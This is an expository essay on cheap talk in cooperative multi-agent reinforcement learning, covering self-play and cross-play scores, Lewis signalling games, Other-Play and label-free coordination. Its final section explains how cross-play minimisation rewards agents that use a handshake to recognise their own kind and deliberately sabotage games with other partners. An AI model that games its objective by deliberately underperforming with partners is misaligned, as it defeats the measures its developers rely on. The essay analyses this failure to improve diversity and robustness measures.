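# Cheap talk in multi-agent coordination: how free signals defeat measures of diversity and robustness

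## Cooperative games, unfamiliar partners and free signals

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Game theorists have studied it for about four decades, mostly to find out when a listener has reason to believe it. It also occurs in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Many of these environments let agents send each other free messages, which makes it harder to measure how different two agents are, or how well an agent would cope with a partner it has never met. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) list this problem among the limitations of their own training method. They call cheap talk "a very tricky case" for defining diversity or robustness because "signals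 have no implicit meaning".

### Self-play and cross-play

The games considered here have two players. At each step, each player observes some information about the game's state and picks an action, and both receive the same reward. A player's policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing its next action from what it has observed. J(a, b) is the expected total reward when policy a plays with policy b. It measures the pair rather than either policy alone, because a policy can do very well with one partner and very badly with another.

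Much of the difficulty comes from ties between equally good ways to play. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of two friends playing rock-paper-scissors who are trying to throw the same hand. All three ways to match are equally good, so if each friend picks at random, they match one time in three. With practice they settle on one hand, say rock, and then always match. This habit is a convention, an arbitrary choice among several workable ways of playing a cooperative game together. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, and Sarkar and colleagues cite his book on conventions for their own definition.

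Self-play means that an agent plays with a copy of itself, or with the partner it trained with. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs or populations. Researchers also use both terms for the resulting scores. Suppose a game gives one point when both players choose the same move, and one training run has settled on rock and another on paper. Then the self-play scores, J(rock, rock) and J(paper, paper), are both 1, while the cross-play score, J(rock, paper), is 0, even though neither agent made a mistake.

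In some games the two seats differ, so that the player in the first seat has another job from the player in the second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, then average over both ways of seating the strangers:

XP(a, b) = ½ [J(a₁, b₂) + J(b₁, a₂)]

Here a₁ is the member of pair a that plays in the first seat, b₂ is the member of pair b that plays in the second, and so on. Researchers track the gap between the two averages, self-play minus cross-play. A small gap means that agents do about as well with strangers as with familiar partners, and a large one suggests that they rely on arbitrary conventions.

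Zero-shot coordination is cooperation at first meeting with an independently trained partner, without prior agreement. In the strict version, the two developers may agree only on the training algorithm. Few researchers can have several teams build the same algorithm from scratch, so the usual test runs one program several times with different random seeds and pairs the resulting agents. Wolski and colleagues checked this shortcut for Other-Play, a training method that stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. They varied the code-level details and kept the eleven versions that could play competently. The average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, not a meaningful difference, though they tested only one game and one method. A more demanding test pairs agents with partners trained by different methods; *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*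 (2026) reports this as "held-out" cross-play, alongside the two ordinary scores.

### The early Hanabi result

The best-known early demonstration of the gap between self-play, where an agent plays with a copy of itself, and play with strangers comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own, and they try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) ran the same learning program many times. They took agents from ten of the best runs, added one from a second program, and had every pair play a thousand games. In the two-player game, each agent scored 20 or more in self-play. Scores fell sharply when agents played with each other, and some agents scored essentially nothing with any of the others. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation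 in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) summarised the result as 20 to 22 points in self-play and 0 to 5 between strangers.

Bard and colleagues also looked at what the agents had learned. One used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as probably safe to discard. Another used the choice of colour to indicate which card its partner could play. If paired, these two could easily misread each other's hints. The scoring made the collapse look steeper, because a team that misplayed three cards got zero for the whole game, however many cards it had already placed. Bard and colleagues thought this rule mattered a good deal when agents played with unfamiliar partners.

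Those numbers are out of date. Other-Play agents later did better with human partners than self-play agents had, as *The Convention Gap* (2026) recounts. Language models may behave differently again. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that mixed one Grok 3 Mini agent (14.9 points in self-play) with o4-mini agents (11.3) scored between the two. That is a single pairing, and the paper treats the evidence as preliminary. A plausible explanation is that language models were trained on text about how people play, so they start with common ground that agents trained from scratch lack. Hanabi is still used to test play with unfamiliar partners, and the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers stand-ins for human players as standard partners.

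### Why developers want varied partners

Sarkar and colleagues describe the same failure in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. An agent trained by self-play can learn to expect its partner to bring onions from the right. If a person brings them from the left, the agent faces a situation it has never seen. The natural remedy is to train the agent with many partners who do things differently, in the hope that its eventual partner will resemble one of them. Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions, trained an agent on the set and had 25 people play with it. In one kitchen layout, it scored an average of 3.68, compared with 2.08 for an agent trained by self-play alone.

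Test partners also need to be varied. Canaan and colleagues point out that if the partners in a test pool are nearly identical, one narrow strategy can do well with all of them, so a good result is weak evidence that an agent will do well with other partners. If the pool is fixed and public, developers can tailor their agents to it.

Developers therefore need both a diversity measure, which is meant to express how different the strategies in a population are, and a robustness measure, which is meant to express how well an agent does with partners it has not met. Both are calculated from cross-play scores. A low score between two competent agents suggests that they follow different conventions, and high scores with many unfamiliar partners suggest that an agent is robust.

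### What counts as cheap talk

In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) described cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) divided a learning agent's actions into environment actions, which change the state of the game and the reward, and communication actions, which only appear among the other agent's observations at the next step. Communication is cheap talk when a communication action subtracts nothing from the agent's reward. Most methods for getting agents to communicate assume a channel of this kind, according to Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

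A signal is cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and does not affect the reward directly. It can still affect the reward a great deal by changing what the partner does.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes a costly signal as a message whose cost differs between kinds of sender. This cost, which cheap talk lacks, makes the message credible because senders who face a high cost won't fake it. A verifiable disclosure doesn't need such a cost, because the receiver can check the content or the rules forbid false statements. Hints in Hanabi are true by rule, though they aren't free, since they use up a limited supply of tokens.

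Ordinary actions can also carry information. In an example from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a sender receives one of two equally likely messages and chooses among three actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points. The receiver guesses the message from the action alone, and a correct guess earns a further ζ points. If the sender always takes the 4, the receiver has to guess blindly and the team's expected score is 4 + ζ/2. If the sender takes the 4 for one message and the 3 for the other, the expected score is 3.5 + ζ, which is higher when ζ exceeds 1. This signal is not cheap talk, because the sender gives up a point each time it takes the 3.

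### Why a signal may tell the receiver nothing

Free signals can carry information. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two assumptions economists have sometimes made, that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that it is never credible. But a free signal can also tell the receiver nothing new. This happens for three reasons, which call for different fixes.

The sender may have a motive to mislead. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that no free message can inform the receiver when one side's gain is the other's loss, or when the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a result of the second kind for a model in which every type of sender, well-meaning or not, gains when the receiver cooperates. If one message made cooperation more likely, every sender would choose it, so the receiver would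 learn nothing from it and have no reason to respond to it. Consistent with this, in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), cheap talk helped prosocial agents but not self-interested ones, who learned to negotiate fairly only over a verifiable and binding channel. When two players share one reward, the sender has no motive to mislead, because any loss to a deceived partner is also a loss to the deceiver.

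Communication can also fail because the two agents share no code. The Stanford AI Lab post shows a basketball player making a hand signal to his team. His teammates understand it from practice, but to an outsider it could mean almost anything, even though the player isn't lying. Agents from separate training runs are in the outsider's position, even when each run has produced a code that works well among its own agents. Practicing together would give them a shared code, but it wouldn't remove a motive to mislead.

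The task may also need no message. If the receiver already knows everything that bears on its choice, a message adds nothing, however honest the sender and however well they understand each other, and nothing needs fixing. Messages that have no effect can still follow a pattern. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on small matrix games with a free channel and found a case in which messages gave information about the sender's next action but had no influence on the other agent or on the game. The pattern was a by-product of the task and of how they had built the agents. An observer who looked only at the sender would have concluded that the two agents were communicating.

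### The lamp game

A small invented game isolates the case where players don't need messages to complete the task. The author calculated its numbers rather than measuring them in an experiment.

Two players play a game for ten steps. At each step, each player lights a lamp red, blue, green or yellow, both at the same moment, and sees the other's lamp. Then both choose Work or Idle, again at the same moment. The team earns 1 if both choose Work and 0 otherwise.

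Lighting a lamp carries no penalty, commits the player to nothing and does not affect the reward, so the lamps are cheap talk. They are also an extraneous signal, which agents can send and observe but do not need in order to do the task well. If the partner works, working earns 1 and idling earns 0; if the partner idles, the step earns 0 either way. Working is therefore never worse than idling, and the lamps cannot help the players do better than always working. The lamps would become useful if the rules changed slightly so that Work earned the point on some steps and Idle on others, and only one player could see which. The other player would then need that information. If instead the team earned its point only when the two colours matched, the lamps would affect the reward and stop being cheap talk, and the players would need to settle on a convention, as the two friends did with rock.

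Policy A always shows red and always works. It scores one point for each step on which its partner also works. It therefore scores the maximum, J(A, A) = 10, with a copy of itself, and 5 on average with a partner that chooses between Work and Idle with equal probability.

The players earn the full 10 only if both work at every step. This fixes all twenty choices between Work and Idle but leaves the twenty lamp colours free, so there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to colour a perfect game. A policy that always shows green and always works looks different from A at every step, yet it earns 10 both with a copy of itself and with A. Sarkar and colleagues propose a test that swaps the behaviour of two agents. If the reward stays the same, the differences between them are probably irrelevant to the task. The lamp colours are irrelevant in this sense, so a sound diversity measure should be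 zero for any population of policies that earn the full 10 in self-play.

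## Why a free signal has no meaning of its own

A player in the lamp game who sees a green lamp cannot work out what green stands for, or whether it stands for anything. Misunderstanding the colours does the players no harm, because they don't need messages. A game where one player needs the other's message, and a misunderstanding does do harm, shows more clearly where a signal's meaning comes from.

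### Lewis's signalling game

Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), set out to explain how people come to use words in settled ways without having agreed to. In the signalling game named after him, a sender sees which of three equally likely states the world is in and shows a receiver one of three symbols. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks one of three actions. Each state has one right action, and both players score 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

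To score every time, the sender needs a different symbol for each state, and the receiver has to read them correctly. There are three choices of symbol for the first state, two for the second and one for the third, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes, all equally good. W. V. Quine, in his foreword to Lewis's book, called "a certain indifference" the keynote of convention. The syllable "big" could have meant "small", and English would work just as well.

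Now let two pairs of agents learn this game separately, each settling on one of the six codes at random, and let the sender from one pair play with the receiver from the other. One time in six they happen to have the same code, and the receiver is always right. Half the time their codes agree on a single symbol, so the receiver is right in one state out of three. One time in three the codes agree on nothing, and the receiver is always wrong. The average score is

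1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

The receiver could have scored the same by ignoring the symbol and guessing. With n states and n symbols, the average score is 1/n, again the same as chance. In a test with only a few pairs, the average could easily differ from this, since a pair can score anywhere from 0 to 1 by luck.

An old objection to calling language conventional is that the first speakers would have needed a language in which to agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell, who found it hard to imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement. Each person chooses according to what they expect the others to do, and once a pattern is established, everyone has a reason to follow it because everyone else does. Agents that train together develop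 a code in much the same way, with sender and receiver each adapting to what the other does.

### Babbling

Agents with a free channel may also fail to develop a code. Suppose the sender picks symbols without regard to the state, and the receiver takes the same action whatever the symbol. Game theorists call this babbling. It is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The sender would gain nothing by making the symbols informative, because the receiver ignores them, and the receiver would gain nothing by listening, because the symbols are unrelated to the state. This argument relies only on messages being free, so every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when both players want exactly the same thing. In Lewis's three-state game, babbling gives an average payoff of 1/3.

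Learning can also get stuck on a code that only partly works. Suppose the sender uses one symbol for both the first and second states, and either of the two remaining symbols for the third. The receiver is always right in the third state but has to guess between two actions in the other two, so the pair scores 2/3. If the sender tried using one of the third state's symbols for the second state, the receiver would take it to mean the third, so the sender can't fix the code unless the receiver also changes its responses.

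It is hard to rule out babbling without first giving the messages some meaning. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) argues for expecting informative equilibria, but requires players to use monotonic strategies. Roughly, a sender never sends a lower message in a higher state, and a receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. Under a standard regularity condition, repeatedly removing strategies that are no better than some alternative then leaves only one equilibrium. The argument suits messages with an order that both players already know, such as numbers or grades, whereas four coloured lamps have no such order.

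### When the sender has a motive to mislead

Economists have mostly studied talk between players whose interests conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model. In its best-known special case, the state t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to t, and the sender wants the action to be t + b, where b measures the sender's bias. Each player loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal.

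When the bias b is 0.1, a sender who saw 0.5 would report 0.6 if the receiver believed every report, so precise reports can't be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. In this special case, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, which allows at most two when b is 0.1, divided at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 on hearing "low" and 0.65 on hearing "high". A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like the action to be 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no sender on either side of the line gains by lying. The receiver's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 under babbling. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.25 or more leaves only babbling.

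Conflict therefore limits how much the receiver can learn, but it doesn't determine which symbol stands for which interval. The two players could swap "low" and "high" and do just as well. When two agents share one reward, b is zero and the limit disappears, but the choice of symbols is still arbitrary.

### Shuffling the symbols

*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes how this affects learning agents. If a sender permutes the symbols on a free channel and its receiver adjusts to match, the pair's score doesn't change. But a sender and receiver that have permuted the symbols differently can't understand each other. Bullard and colleagues addressed this by giving the signals unequal costs.

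Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, had turned the same kind of symmetry into a training method. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play pick one of the nine because those are worth more, but two agents trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that a stranger can single out without labels, so agents trained with Other-Play choose it and score 0.9 with each other.

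The method trains an agent against relabelled copies of its partner. If Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ is one of them drawn at random, Other-Play looks for the pair of policies that maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and E is the average over φ. Hu and colleagues prove that this equals the score when each player independently plays a uniform mixture of all relabelled versions of its policy. Any advantage that depends on particular labels disappears in the mixture.

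They apply this to levers and to the card colours in Hanabi, but it carries over to a message channel in a few lines. Let σ(m | s) be the probability that the sender chooses symbol m in state s. A random relabelling, unknown to the receiver, turns m into the symbol x that the receiver sees. With n interchangeable symbols, m becomes x with probability 1/n, whatever m and x are. So the probability of seeing x in state s is

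P(x | s) = Σₘ σ(m | s) × 1/n = 1/n

because the probabilities σ(m | s) add up to 1. This is the same number for every state. By Bayes' rule, P(s | x) = P(s), so after seeing the symbol the receiver should believe exactly what it believed before. This is true of any code the sender might use. When a pair has only one message and no shared labels, it can do no better than babble, even though both players want to communicate and neither would lie.

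In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues treated the five card colours as interchangeable. Agents from their base program averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left self-play almost unchanged at 23.93. But some private conventions survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours doesn't break this convention, because it depends on the difference between a colour hint and other moves. The argument above covers only signals that are fully interchangeable. The four lamps meet this condition, and a player must light one at every step, so nobody can send a message by leaving them all off.

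### "Same again" and "changed"

The derivation was for a single message. If agents use the channel repeatedly and the relabelling stays fixed throughout a game, a repeated symbol still arrives as a repeated symbol. The receiver can't tell which colour the sender chose, but it can tell repetition from change. Over ten steps a player can show 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of lamp colours. Fixed relabelling makes many of these equivalent, but 43,947 distinct patterns remain, which is plenty for a code.

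But separately trained agents may disagree about what the patterns mean. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found this while formalizing games without shared labels in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their label-free coordination game, each developer receives the same problem under a random relabelling, trains a full team on it and contributes one member. The contributed agents then play together in the original problem. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play was the best possible method here, but their proof assumed that Other-Play's objective has a single best solution.

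Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first pull before the second. With no labels to tell the levers apart, they can only pull at random in the first round. If they match, two rules work equally well for the second round, one where both players repeat their lever and one where both switch. If they don't match, they pull at random again under either rule.

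Two players who follow the same rule average 0.5, because they match in the first round half the time and always match in the second. Other-Play doesn't favor either rule, because both reach the highest score possible under it. But a repeater and a switcher who match in the first round always miss in the second, so they average −0.5. If half the training runs learn each rule, players from different runs average 0, the same as if they pulled levers at random throughout.

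The same tie arises in the variant of the lamp game where only one player can see whether Work or Idle earns the point. Each is equally likely at each step, both players see the score after every step, and a random relabelling of the colours stays fixed for the whole game. The averages below are calculated, not measured. If the uninformed player ignores the lamps, the team averages 5 points out of 10. If the informed player instead repeats its previous colour for Work and changes colour for Idle, a partner who knows this rule has to guess at the first step, when there is no previous colour, but gets the other nine right, so the team averages 9.5. A team that shares the opposite rule also averages 9.5. If the two players follow opposite rules, they get every step after the first wrong and average 0.5. When both rules are equally common, random pairs therefore average 5, the same as when the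 uninformed player ignores the lamps.

A more flexible partner would do much better if it knew that the other player followed one of these two rules. It could guess at the first two steps, work out the rule from the second score, and average 9. Treutlein and colleagues point to earlier work in which agents learn to interpret each other's messages during play. To do this, an agent needs feedback within the game and practice at using it. An agent that has met only its own rule in self-play has had no chance to learn this skill.

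Treutlein and colleagues also tried to break the tie beforehand. Their method trains up to 32 candidate policies, feeds label-free records of their play to a fixed, randomly initialised neural network, and keeps the policy with the highest average output. They prove that a suitable version of this method is optimal in the label-free game, and in two small games it brought cross-play close to the best possible score. They still considered it an unsatisfactory answer to zero-shot coordination, because all the developers must agree on the same arbitrary tie-breaking function, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to exclude such prior arrangements. They suggest letting developers share high-level ideas but no random seeds, parameters or code, and admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

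A shared preference for simplicity might settle the choice more naturally. Repeating a lever that has just worked seems simpler than switching, and Treutlein and colleagues mention this as a plausible basis for choosing. But a preference for sameness or simplicity helps only if both parties describe the situation in the same way, because whether two people are doing the same thing depends on how one describes their actions. In Lewis's example, when a telephone call is cut off, one person should call back while the other waits. The two appear to be doing different things, but both could be following the rule "call back if and only if you made the original call".

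### Meaning shared in advance

All of this assumes that the players have no common language before the game starts, but people usually do. Farrell, in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), accepted that any reassignment of messages to meanings within a cheap-talk model gives another equilibrium. But he argued that because real speakers already share a language, a listener understands an unexpected message and only has to decide whether to believe it.

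This gives players a way out of babbling. Suppose the two players in Lewis's game are babbling, and the sender says in plain English, "It's the second state." Farrell calls such an unused message a neologism. The receiver understands it and can ask who would want to send it. Only a sender in the second state would want the receiver to believe it, because in any other state both players would lose if the receiver did. The receiver should therefore believe it, which ends the babbling. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism can upset it. This test rules out some implausible equilibria, but Farrell found games in which no equilibrium passes it. Farrell and Rabin's discussion of when talk is credible also concerns listeners who understand the words.

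Experiments give this some support. In *Meaning and credibility in the lab* (Lai and Lim, 2018), people played games using messages with literal meanings. Players reached a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and the credibility of the neologism predicted how senders departed from equilibrium. In a second set of games, the players had no common language, so a new message could get a meaning only through play.

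*Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, 1998) examines how such meanings develop. The experimenters gave players messages that initially meant nothing and had them play repeatedly within a group. Where sender and receiver wanted the same outcome, the players largely learned to communicate. This fits Lewis's account, since their codes came from a shared history of play. A newcomer from another group would have had to learn the code from the beginning.

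Players can also share a language only partly. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) models a pre-existing language shared to different degrees, and its predictions depend on the degree. *Fragile meaning*, a 2024 experiment, concerns people who have words in common without each knowing which words the other knows. Its abstract calls this "more insidious" than having no common language.

Signals usually have no literal meaning for agents trained from scratch. A human player might take a green lamp to mean "go", but an agent may receive only an index, such as symbol 3 of 4, and calling that symbol green in the documentation does not change what the agent can learn. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude outside associations like the one between green and "go". They contrast their setting with Thomas Schelling's question of where to meet a friend one has lost in New York City, which people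 can answer because some places stand out to everyone.

### Signals that resemble what they stand for

A signal might be understood without a common language if it resembles what it refers to. A customer who doesn't speak the shopkeeper's language can hold up one finger for one basket, or wave a red hat to ask for strawberries. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses these examples to introduce hint-guess, a card game that tests whether agents can also communicate through resemblance.

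Each player has five face-up cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one card from its own hand. The guesser then picks a card, and both score 1 if it matches the target. The hint is free and has no fixed meaning, but it may look like the target. Sometimes the players have to reason by elimination. If the hinter holds 1B and 3C and the guesser holds 1B and 2A, a hint of 3C suggests 2A, because if the target were 1B, the hinter would have shown its own 1B.

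Agents with ordinary neural networks scored about 0.85 in self-play but only 0.27 in cross-play, about the same as random play (0.28), so each run had developed a private code. Adding Other-Play to the same kind of network raised the cross-play score only to 0.35, and self-play fell to the same level. Ma and colleagues got better results from a network that compares the features of each possible action directly with the features of the cards on view. That network could represent the similarity between a hint of 2B and a target of 2B.

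Agents with this network split into two groups. One group hinted with the card most like the target, and its agents from separate runs scored 0.77 together. The other hinted with the card least like the target, and its agents scored 0.71 together. Agents from different groups scored close to zero together. Resemblance had reduced a huge number of possible codes to two, but the agents could still choose either "like means like" or "like means unlike", much as relabelling left them with "same again" and "changed".

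In this version of the game, agents that matched similar cards scored 0.82 in self-play and agents that matched dissimilar cards scored 0.72, so a developer who kept only the best-scoring runs would probably end up with the first kind. Selecting by score would not have separated the two kinds of agents in a second version, where each player held three cards numbered from 0 to 19. When the network's encoding of the numbers reflected their order, one group of agents matched both hands in the same order and the other matched them in reverse, and each group scored about 0.92.

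People came to the game already preferring to use similarity. Ma and colleagues recruited ten students from one university, who scored 0.75 with one another and 0.77 when an agent from the similarity group did the guessing. Those agents picked the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games, although they had never trained on human data. The sample is small, but the result suggests that resemblance works between people because they agree on how to use it as well as on what looks alike.

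### Conventions among language models

Agents built on language models start with a vocabulary. If one shows a green lamp or writes "I will work", another can interpret the signal using the text they both learned from. These agents are much closer to Farrell's speakers than to agents for which green is symbol 3 of 4.

LLM agents also form new conventions when the words' existing meanings don't determine which one to use. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly drew two agents from a population and had each choose a name from a list. The agents succeeded if their choices matched. They remembered their own recent encounters but had no view of the population as a whole, yet shared names still spread through it. Some names were more likely to win than others, and this could happen even when a single agent with no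 history showed no preference.

For Lewis's players, who are indifferent between names, every name would have been equally likely. A bias toward certain names makes two populations built on the same model more likely than chance to agree, which helps strangers coordinate as long as they have the same biases. Populations built on different models may have different biases. Agents that share a vocabulary also do not have to use it literally. If training rewards two agents only for their joint score, they do equally well with "green" for Work and "red" for Idle or with the reverse, and English usage affects which convention they adopt only through the habits they started with.

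## How agents trained to be incompatible recognise each other

A developer who wants partners with different conventions can train the same program many times, but the runs often settle on the same easy convention. Cross-play minimisation instead trains each new agent to score well with its own kind and badly with the agents already in the collection. This finds conventions that repeated self-play misses. It can also produce agents that use a handshake, which is an action or signal that lets an agent find out whether its partner is of its own kind. If the partner is not, the agent loses on purpose, which is called sabotage.

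### Why a low score with strangers looks like a new convention

Sarkar and colleagues give the example of two pairs of cooks in Overcooked who divide the work in the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. A measure that compares their movements would rate the pairs as very different, although the cooks could swap partners without lowering their scores. Cross-play minimisation uses the score instead, so a new agent counts as different only if it scores badly with the earlier ones.

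A short derivation supports this choice. Suppose a future partner will follow one of several conventions, and p(π) is the probability that it follows convention π. Score a collection of agents by how well its best-matching member does with that partner, averaged over the possible partners. Adding an agent that plays π then raises the collection's score by at least

p(π) × [ J(π, π) − max J(π, π*) ]

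where π* ranges over the agents already in the collection. The bracket is the new agent's self-play score minus its cross-play score with the most compatible earlier agent. Training can't easily estimate p(π), so Sarkar and colleagues leave it out and train the new agent to maximise

J(π, π) − α max J(π, π*)

where α sets the weight on being incompatible. They train agents one at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed, which they found more stable than training them all together.

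The method does well in the Blind Bandits game, where two players each make a series of left or right moves without seeing the other's. One reward requires only that the first player start with left and the second player end with left. The other requires one exact sequence from both players. With three moves each, random play earns the first reward a quarter of the time and the second one time in 64, so self-play converges on the first. A rival method that rewards differences in action probabilities almost always produced two agents that earned the easy reward, since there are many ways to earn it. When α is 1, a second agent that copies the easy convention scores zero, because its cross-play score is subtracted from its self-play score and the two are equal. The harder convention keeps its full score because it is incompatible with the first, and the second agent consistently found it in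 ten repetitions.

The players in Blind Bandits can't see each other's moves, so neither can discover who its partner is. In most games they can.

### LIPO and its theorem

*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) developed the idea into a method called LIPO, which trains a whole population at once. Each agent maximises its self-play score minus a weight times its cross-play score with the other agent it is most compatible with. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) warns that training all the agents at once may be unstable.

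LIPO rests on a theorem that incompatible policies are not similar. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, adapted it to their own setting, in a form that is easy to follow. Call two partners b and b′ ε-similar if, with any teammate, every possible course of play is nearly as likely with one as with the other, to within a fraction ε. An agent's expected score is the sum of the scores of all courses of play, each multiplied by its probability. Replacing b with b′ shrinks none of those probabilities by more than the fraction ε, so as long as scores are never negative,

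J(a, b′) ≥ (1 − ε) J(a, b)

If agent a scores 10 with b and less than 8 with b′, then b and b′ cannot be 0.2-similar. A large enough drop in score therefore proves that the two partners behave differently.

But the theorem covers any difference in behaviour, including differences unrelated to how the partners do the task. In the lamp game, a course of play includes the lamp colours and whatever an agent does after seeing a colour that its own kind never shows. Two agents can therefore satisfy the theorem even if they do the task the same way and differ only in how they treat strangers.

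LIPO found more solutions than the methods that Charakorn and colleagues compared it with, in tests that included a one-step matrix game and a task in which two moving points have to meet at a landmark. It was also better at finding solutions that work but earn less reward. In an Overcooked variant with several recipes, a general-purpose agent trained with a LIPO population was more robust than one trained with the comparison populations. Charakorn and colleagues also list the preferred recipes of eight agents from a single run. Two preferred tomato and carrot salad, and two preferred chopped lettuce. These duplicates could mean that the agents told each other apart by something other than the recipe, or that training failed to separate them, and the list isn't enough to tell which.

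LIPO's objective can also go wrong even when it is optimised perfectly. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a game in which players meet at one of four corners, some worth more than others. A useful collection would contain one policy for each corner. Its self-play scores add up to 36 and its cross-play terms to 48, so the objective gives it 36 − 48α. A collection that covers each of the two best corners twice and ignores the others gets 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α.

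### A handshake in the kitchen

Sarkar and colleagues show how recognition can arise in Overcooked. At the start of the game, one cook puts a plate down in a strange place. A partner from the same training run has learned to pick it up, while a partner from any other run has no reason to and keeps fetching onions. The first cook checks whether the plate has gone to tell which kind of partner it has. If the plate has gone, the two make soup as usual. If not, the first cook spoils the game, for example by doing nothing until time runs out.

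The two cooks may divide the work the same way the stranger does, and they would have done well together if the first cook had kept cooking. But the first cook stopped, so the cross-play score is close to zero and the training objective counts the new agent as a new convention.

In self-play, this loses only the second or two spent moving a plate, because self-play leaves most of an agent's behaviour undetermined. The cook's partner in self-play always picks up the plate, so the cook never encounters a plate that is still there. It could respond to one by cooking, idling or blocking the doorway, and its self-play score would be the same. Only the cross-play term affects what the cook does in that situation, and that term rewards a low score.

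In the lamp game, agents can recognise each other without giving up any reward. Policy A always shows red and always works. Policy B always shows green, and works at a given step only if its partner has just shown green. Two copies of B see green every time and earn the full 10. When B plays with A, it sees red at every step and idles, so the pair earns 0. The training objective therefore gives B a value of 10 − 0 × α = 10, and no policy can do better, because 10 is the highest possible self-play score and 0 the lowest possible cross-play score. A policy that shows green and always works gets 10 − 10α. B therefore scores higher for any positive α, even though there is only one sensible way to do the task and B already does it that way with its own copies.

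A handshake can raise an agent's value under the objective even when it lowers the self-play score. Suppose the lamps are removed and the players see each other's choices after each step. An agent could idle at the first step and work from then on only if its partner idled too. It loses a point in self-play and earns 9, but it still scores 0 with A. Its value is 9, compared with 10 − 10α for an agent that always works, so the handshake has the higher value whenever α is above 0.1. Sarkar and colleagues used weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 in their three environments, all above this threshold. The lamp-game figures are hand calculations, and a learning program might not find the handshake, but they show that the objective rewards it.

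The probability p(π) would have ruled these agents out, but it dropped out of the objective. People rarely put a plate in an odd place and then refuse to work if nobody picks it up. Sarkar and colleagues point out that such a policy would have a very low p(π), so adding it to the collection hardly helps with real partners, whatever its cross-play score.

Sarkar and colleagues looked for the problem in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions, and both must move one or two places left or right at the same time. They score when they land on the same spot. A game lasts two steps, and a player who steps off the line ends it with a large penalty. The researchers trained one agent by self-play, then a second by cross-play minimisation alone. In 16% of games between the two agents, a player stepped off the line, a move that no sensible convention would include.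 The second agent also averaged only 1.616 out of a possible 2 in self-play, because it made worse moves in some positions to set up the handshake it used to recognise its partner.

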